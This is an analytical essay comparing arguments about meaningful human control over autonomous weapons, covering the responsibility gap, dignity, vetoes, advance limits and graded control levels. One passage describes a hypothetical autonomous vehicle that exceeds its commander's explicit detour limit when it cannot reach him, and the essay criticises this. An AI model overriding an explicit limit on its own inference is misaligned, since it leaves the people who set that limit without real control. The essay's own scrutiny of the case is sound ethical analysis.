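Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that machines can't judge who is a threat in close combat on the ground. He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use the surroundings and the child's behaviour to work out which, while a model only compares the image with patterns it has learned. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer things to misidentify.

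His main example is his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were hit.

The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since an experienced leader with several sources of information got it wrong. Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions in the reports might have helped. The story better supports the claim about answering for an attack, because Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

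*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives a better reason to keep people involved. Machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes no soldier would make. A machine could therefore make fewer mistakes than people on average and still make some that a person would have caught. This supports having people and machines check each other.

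Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, questions whether the person's check is worth much. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he imagines soldiers who have heard only that a threat involves a white van. Any white van they see might be harmless, so they have to rely on clues such as how it moves and whether it behaves unusually for the area. Santoro argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which he considers a poor basis for killing someone. He also argues that if a situation is too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data, a tired operator probably won't handle it well either.

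This dilemma leaves out information that the model doesn't have. The soldier at the barrier who recognises the farmer is using ordinary knowledge, which engineers could in principle add to the model, but nobody has done so by the time the pickup comes round the bend. People can also sometimes make sense of a new situation from a single clue, such as a driver holding a white shirt out of the window. Santoro's argument is right, but it applies only to an operator who has no source of information besides the model's video.

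He is also right that someone should decide in advance how to weigh missed attackers against dead farmers. Otherwise each operator will apply a different standard, which may change over the course of a night shift. But a fixed weighting doesn't determine whether a particular shot is proportionate, because that also depends on who is standing near the pickup, which an army can't know when it sets the weights months before an attack.

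The type of target matters too. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) replies to the objection that no algorithm can tell whether someone is a combatant or has surrendered. He says the objection applies to weapons that target people, and that an army could limit a weapon to targets such as air defence systems and tracked vehicles. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons whom Deveraux quotes, concedes that robots could plausibly recognise surrender in some other types of warfare. Even so, reliably recognising a tank isn't enough to establish that an attack is proportionate, because the machine may not recognise people sheltering beside the tank.

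### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's better-known argument, from 2007, is about blame. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it. The programmers may have warned that its choices would be unpredictable, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. If nobody deserves the blame, there is a *responsibility gap*. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

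Amoroso and Tamburrini develop the legal side of this problem. To convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to establish intent or knowledge. A commander could say that the classifier made a bizarre mistake nobody had foreseen. The manufacturer, the engineers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each say they played only a limited part. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that making the state pay compensation regardless of fault wouldn't solve this, because compensation repairs damage but doesn't condemn a person for a wrong, as a criminal trial does.

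Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the gap doesn't exist, because a chain of people always makes the decisions that lead to a weapon's use. But identifying those people doesn't establish that any of them knew enough to be guilty. Santoro's better answer is that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and that armies could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be judged differently from one who followed the rules and missed it.

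That would close much of the gap but not all of it, since the weapon might still kill a farmer even if everyone acted carefully. Human decisions can also cause deaths for which nobody deserves punishment. US Central Command, for example, found no negligence after a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. But such deaths could become much more common if commanders use weapons whose behaviour they can't predict.

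Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two philosophers who try to specify what a commander must be able to predict. Susanne Burri would hold commanders responsible if they used an autonomous weapon where they couldn't establish that the conditions for permissible killing were met. Johannes Himmelreich says that a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it wouldn't happen without the order. A commander who sends the checkpoint robot to a road it has been tested on might meet these conditions. But in the dry season, when dust leads the model to classify farmers' pickups as hostile, the same order produces different results, so the commander no longer controls the outcome and may not know it.

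The responsibility argument therefore requires that somebody be able to foresee what the weapon will do, but not necessarily that a person approve each attack. Approval is one way to meet this requirement, and setting very narrow limits in advance is another.

### When the target is a person

Another argument for approval concerns the dignity of the people under attack. Sparrow holds that even in war, a decision to kill someone must acknowledge that they are a person. If a machine selects a man and shoots him, nobody has decided whether he should live or die, and Sparrow finds this deeply disrespectful. Burri disagrees and compares the machine to a lion, which isn't being inconsiderate when it hunts its prey.

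This argument would still apply if the machine made no mistakes, so it appeals to people who expect the technology to improve. The Red Cross has similarly proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Kathleen Lawand, who headed the Red Cross's arms unit, as saying that decisions to kill, injure and destroy "must remain with humans". Human Rights Watch, which has coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has also sought a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

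Older weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. If dignity requires a decision about each person, much of ordinary war violates it. If it requires only that someone decide to attack the trench, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon there may have done enough. Approval doesn't guarantee respect either, because an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has hardly acknowledged him as a person.

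The dignity argument explains why so few people object to automatic missile defences. Shooting down a missile can endanger people below, but the target is an object, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

### What would make control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase *meaningful human control* to the centre of the debate in 2013, partly in reaction to the idea that any human involvement is enough. In the group's example, which DiNapoli cites, a person presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but doesn't meaningfully control the weapon.

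Amoroso and Tamburrini use the arguments about error, blame and dignity to define three roles for the person in control. The person must be able to catch the machine's mistakes, be in a position to answer for a crime, and be the one who makes the moral decision. They think control is meaningful only if the person fills all three roles.

A person in the loop needs different things for different roles. To catch mistakes, they need independent information and time. A record of who pressed the key may help a court, even if that person could see nothing. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, cites a list of nine roles that lawmakers might want a person in the loop to play, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and preserving a job for a human. He objects that the phrase "human in the loop" covers them all, so a rule that uses it can be satisfied by someone who is only there for show.

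Hepworth and colleagues summarise four elements that definitions of meaningful human control usually share:

- operators with enough training and information to make sound decisions
- a way to intervene, with enough time to use it
- a tested, predictable and reliable system
- a framework for accountability that covers the system from design to retirement

Only the second element concerns what a person does during the attack, and a veto could satisfy it. Demanding meaningful human control is therefore different from demanding that a person approve every attack, although campaigners and their critics sometimes treat the two demands as one.

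### Making the judgment earlier

Even someone who thinks that only people can judge may accept that they can do it in advance. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after launching an autonomous weapon, and to define the human judgment that it requires throughout the engagement. His proposal has four parts:

- *certification*: the people who plan for or operate the weapon must have trained on it and passed tests
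- *authority*: orders specify which commanders may release it, with higher-level approval for riskier uses
- *restrictions*: staff set the area, the permitted targets and how long the weapon may go without human contact
- *accountability*: units report and investigate mistakes, perhaps in a database like the one for aviation accidents

This is much more specific than Directive 3000.09, which Deveraux criticises for using the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. He also claims, less convincingly, that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. By that standard people control every weapon ever made, including a landmine that kills a farmer's child ten years after a war. Deveraux uses mines as a precedent, including the American Mark 60 CAPTOR, which lay on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected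 a submarine, but ignored surface ships. As the CAPTOR shows, limits set in advance can work well where civilians hardly ever go, but a judgment made when a landmine is laid can be badly wrong years later.

How quickly a commander's limits go out of date depends on the target, as it does with a single approval. Deveraux cites an American paper from 2018 which proposed limiting a weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters. A commander can be fairly sure that the headquarters will still be a military target in an hour. In another of his examples, munitions circle over an enemy supply road and are allowed to attack any group of three or more vehicles. But three lorries might be taking food to a village, and a commander who set the limits that morning wouldn't know.

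Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar criticism of the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. They partly accept this view for targets planners have already located, but not for targets the weapon has to find. Israel's Harpy NG can search for radars for up to nine hours, during which the enemy might move a mobile radar next to a school. They also cite Britain's Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a box drawn by a person. An early version could only work this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could mark the target with a laser.

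People who favour tight human control don't insist on a separate human decision for every warhead. If a crew fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, they still count the crew as having chosen the targets. So one decision about a salvo like this can satisfy their demand for human control of each attack.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) suggests a way to make advance decisions more careful, based on medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. Before a mission, commanders and experts would write an *advance control directive* for the weapon. They would first watch simulations of it at a speed people can follow, slowed down for a missile defence system and sped up for a submarine drone that does nothing for days. This would give them more time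 to deliberate than they would have during an attack. But unlike patients, who decide about their own bodies, they would be making decisions that affect people living near a target who haven't agreed to them. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for this to work.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase "meaningful human command" for a different proposal. They think "control" implies supervising a machine so closely that it loses the advantages of autonomy. They base their proposal on *mission command*, in which a leader tells subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to take, and lets them decide how to do it. The machine would have the same freedom within the commander's intent.

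Their detailed example is an unarmed vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour, and the commander approves this afterwards.

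The vehicle's choice is sensible, but it is a worrying model for weapons. The machine went beyond an explicit limit because it couldn't reach anyone and inferred that the commander would agree. A weapon that did the same could attack outside its permitted area because the link was down. A mistake in evacuating a casualty also mostly harms the commander's own side, while a wrongful attack harms strangers.

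Mission command also relies on subordinates who can answer for what they do. A lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why, and may face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust between a commander and a machine isn't possible in the usual sense. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable. This is close to the collective responsibility that Amoroso and Tamburrini consider no substitute for individual guilt. Hepworth and colleagues' proposal can help decide how to give orders to a robot, but it doesn't show that a robot may decide whom to attack.

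### If the approver knows only what the machine knows

Santoro calls it "optimistic" to expect that people in the loop can reliably correct a system's faults in combat. Under time pressure, they have the same information as the system and less capacity to process it. The drone experiments support him: most people gave way to random advice when they could no longer check the pictures. Michael Carey goes further in his article for the Lieber Institute, arguing that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. He writes that an operator who approves targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

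Instead of dropping the approval step, armies could give the approver a second source of information, or hold fire when none exists. Even an uninformed approver may slow the pace of attacks, which gives other people time to notice a mistake. This benefit is small, and a timer that delays each attack could provide it too.

Santoro would instead have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. This is a good job for a person when single errors do little damage, but it is much riskier with an armed robot, because a pattern appears only after several errors. Dust at the checkpoint increases the robot's flags from about 16 a week to 27, which an alert operator might notice by the end of the first week. By then, a robot that fired at every flag would have shot at about 23 harmless vehicles. Santoro could reply that nobody should have fielded such an inaccurate robot, but a change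 in conditions can also make an accurate robot inaccurate.

### When there is no time to ask

The argument for approval is weakest when an incoming missile is seconds away. If a ship's crew must approve each shot and can't do so in time, people on board may die waiting for a decision that would almost certainly have been to fire. A rule requiring approval without exceptions can therefore lead to deaths while protecting hardly anyone, though this doesn't prove that a machine can judge proportionality.

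People who allow automatic fire in such cases often add that a person can still veto it. Deveraux doubts this means much for systems like Aegis and Patriot, because the crew has little time and tends to trust the machine. He cites Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare such teams to a minotaur, with an animal's head on a human body, because the machine leads and the people follow. He thinks the crew exercises most of its judgment when it positions the system, sets its limits and switches it on. If so, a navy shouldn't present the veto as the main safeguard.

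Deveraux expects analysts to make the same argument about speed for offensive weapons as the pace of battle increases. But an attacking army, unlike a ship's crew facing a missile, usually has some choice about timing. Missing a chance to hit an enemy truck may also lead to deaths later, but less certainly and less immediately than failing to stop a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that human approval ties the pace of attacks to human reaction times. This makes opposing autonomous weapons less likely to start or widen a war by responding to each other faster than anyone can intervene.

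### Who could fairly take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The system and its designers escape most of the blame. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

DiNapoli illustrates this with the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew in its first report and later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, another station could take over the steering without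 the helmsman's agreement. Control shifted by accident, and the crew didn't understand what had happened. According to a ProPublica report that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or installed the system faced any known consequences.

The crew did make mistakes, so a moral crumple zone isn't always an innocent person. The outcome is unfair because no one else is blamed. To avoid this, an army has to ask whether the person it wants to hold responsible could have done better. Devitt gives the usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person acted freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences.

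Under in-the-loop approval, the checkpoint operator meets these conditions if they had time to ask the soldiers at the barrier and didn't, but not if they had only the red box to go on and 20 seconds to decide. In the second case, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever put them there with no other information to check. A commander who ordered operators to accept every high score is responsible for the foreseeable results.

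A veto makes it easier to blame someone unfairly. An operator who needs 13 seconds to stop a robot and has only 10 can't prevent the shot, but the log will record that they didn't press stop. An Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot tactical director in a similar position for not aborting an interceptor. Blaming an operator for not using a veto is fair only if the army has evidence that trained people can usually use it in time.

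Limits set in advance put responsibility on someone with more time and authority. In Carey's scheme, each permission for a weapon to act by itself in an area would record who issued it, when, and when it expires. Investigators could then ask whether the commander had judged the area correctly and whether the weapon had been certified honestly. A commander who let a robot fire on a road during market hours would find that decision hard to justify. But if the testers hadn't told the commander about the dust, the commander would have a good defence, and investigators could turn to the testers.

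Holding the commander who set the limits responsible seems fairer than blaming an operator for a decision they barely made. But it works only if the limits are narrow enough for the commander to foresee the likely results. A commander who signs an order to attack "any hostile vehicle in this province for the next month" won't know about each attack just because they signed it. A person can also approve an individual attack without knowing enough about it, as the strike on the school in Minab suggests.

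### A graded rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to avoid choosing one form of control for every weapon. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person can stop it.
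5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 would be acceptable only for defence against objects such as missiles. Level 3 could be enough for targets that planners had already chosen, or for attacks on people in places without civilians. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would be reasons for more human control. Level 5 would not count as meaningful control unless the limits on area and time were extremely tight.

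This is stricter than ordinary in-the-loop approval, because accepting a single recommendation is level 3 and would need an exception. The extra strictness may not help, because an operator who picks from a list of three targets may check no more carefully than one who accepts or rejects a single target.

The more important difference is in the default rule. The Red Cross would ban some weapons and restrict the others, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid any arrangement below level 2 unless states had specifically allowed it. Their default would stop an army from exploiting a gap in the rules with a new kind of weapon, but it would also let a few states block sensible exceptions, and it would bind only the states that joined the treaty.

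### The ship and the checkpoint

The positions differ less in practice than in the arguments for them. The table applies each position to a ship under missile attack and to the checkpoint robot.

| Position | Ship under missile attack | Checkpoint robot |
|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | May fire by itself under supervision, if states agree on an exception | A person selects the target |
| Red Cross | May fire by itself, with limits and a working veto | A person must choose any human target |
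| Deveraux | May fire by itself within limits set by the crew | Depends on the commander's limits, which could exclude people and wheeled vehicles |
| Hepworth and colleagues | May act within the commander's intent | No clear answer for attacks |
| Santoro | Control through design and monitoring | Control through design and monitoring |
| Carey | The captain selects the automatic mode | A person decides, unless the robot has a high enough rating for a road with civilians |
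| Ramos | May be suitable for automatic fire | A person decides |

Hardly anyone would make the ship's crew approve every interception. The target is an object, a mistake is unlikely if the crew has set good limits, and a delay could kill everyone on board. Fewer people agree if airliners or friendly jets are nearby, because the same limits are then much riskier.

Under most of the positions, a person would stay in charge of the decision to fire at the checkpoint, at least with the current robot. Civilians use the road, attackers look like them, and the soldiers at the barrier may have information the model lacks. Santoro's approach could in theory allow the robot to fire by itself, but a designer who followed his advice about weighing errors would have trouble justifying that when 72% of the robot's flags are wrong.

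The disagreement would begin if engineers built a robot that made far fewer mistakes on that road than soldiers do. Carey could then let it fire by itself, and Santoro would see little reason to have a tired operator overrule it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to select the target unless states had agreed otherwise. The robot's accuracy would make no difference to someone persuaded by the dignity argument if a person were driving the targeted vehicle.
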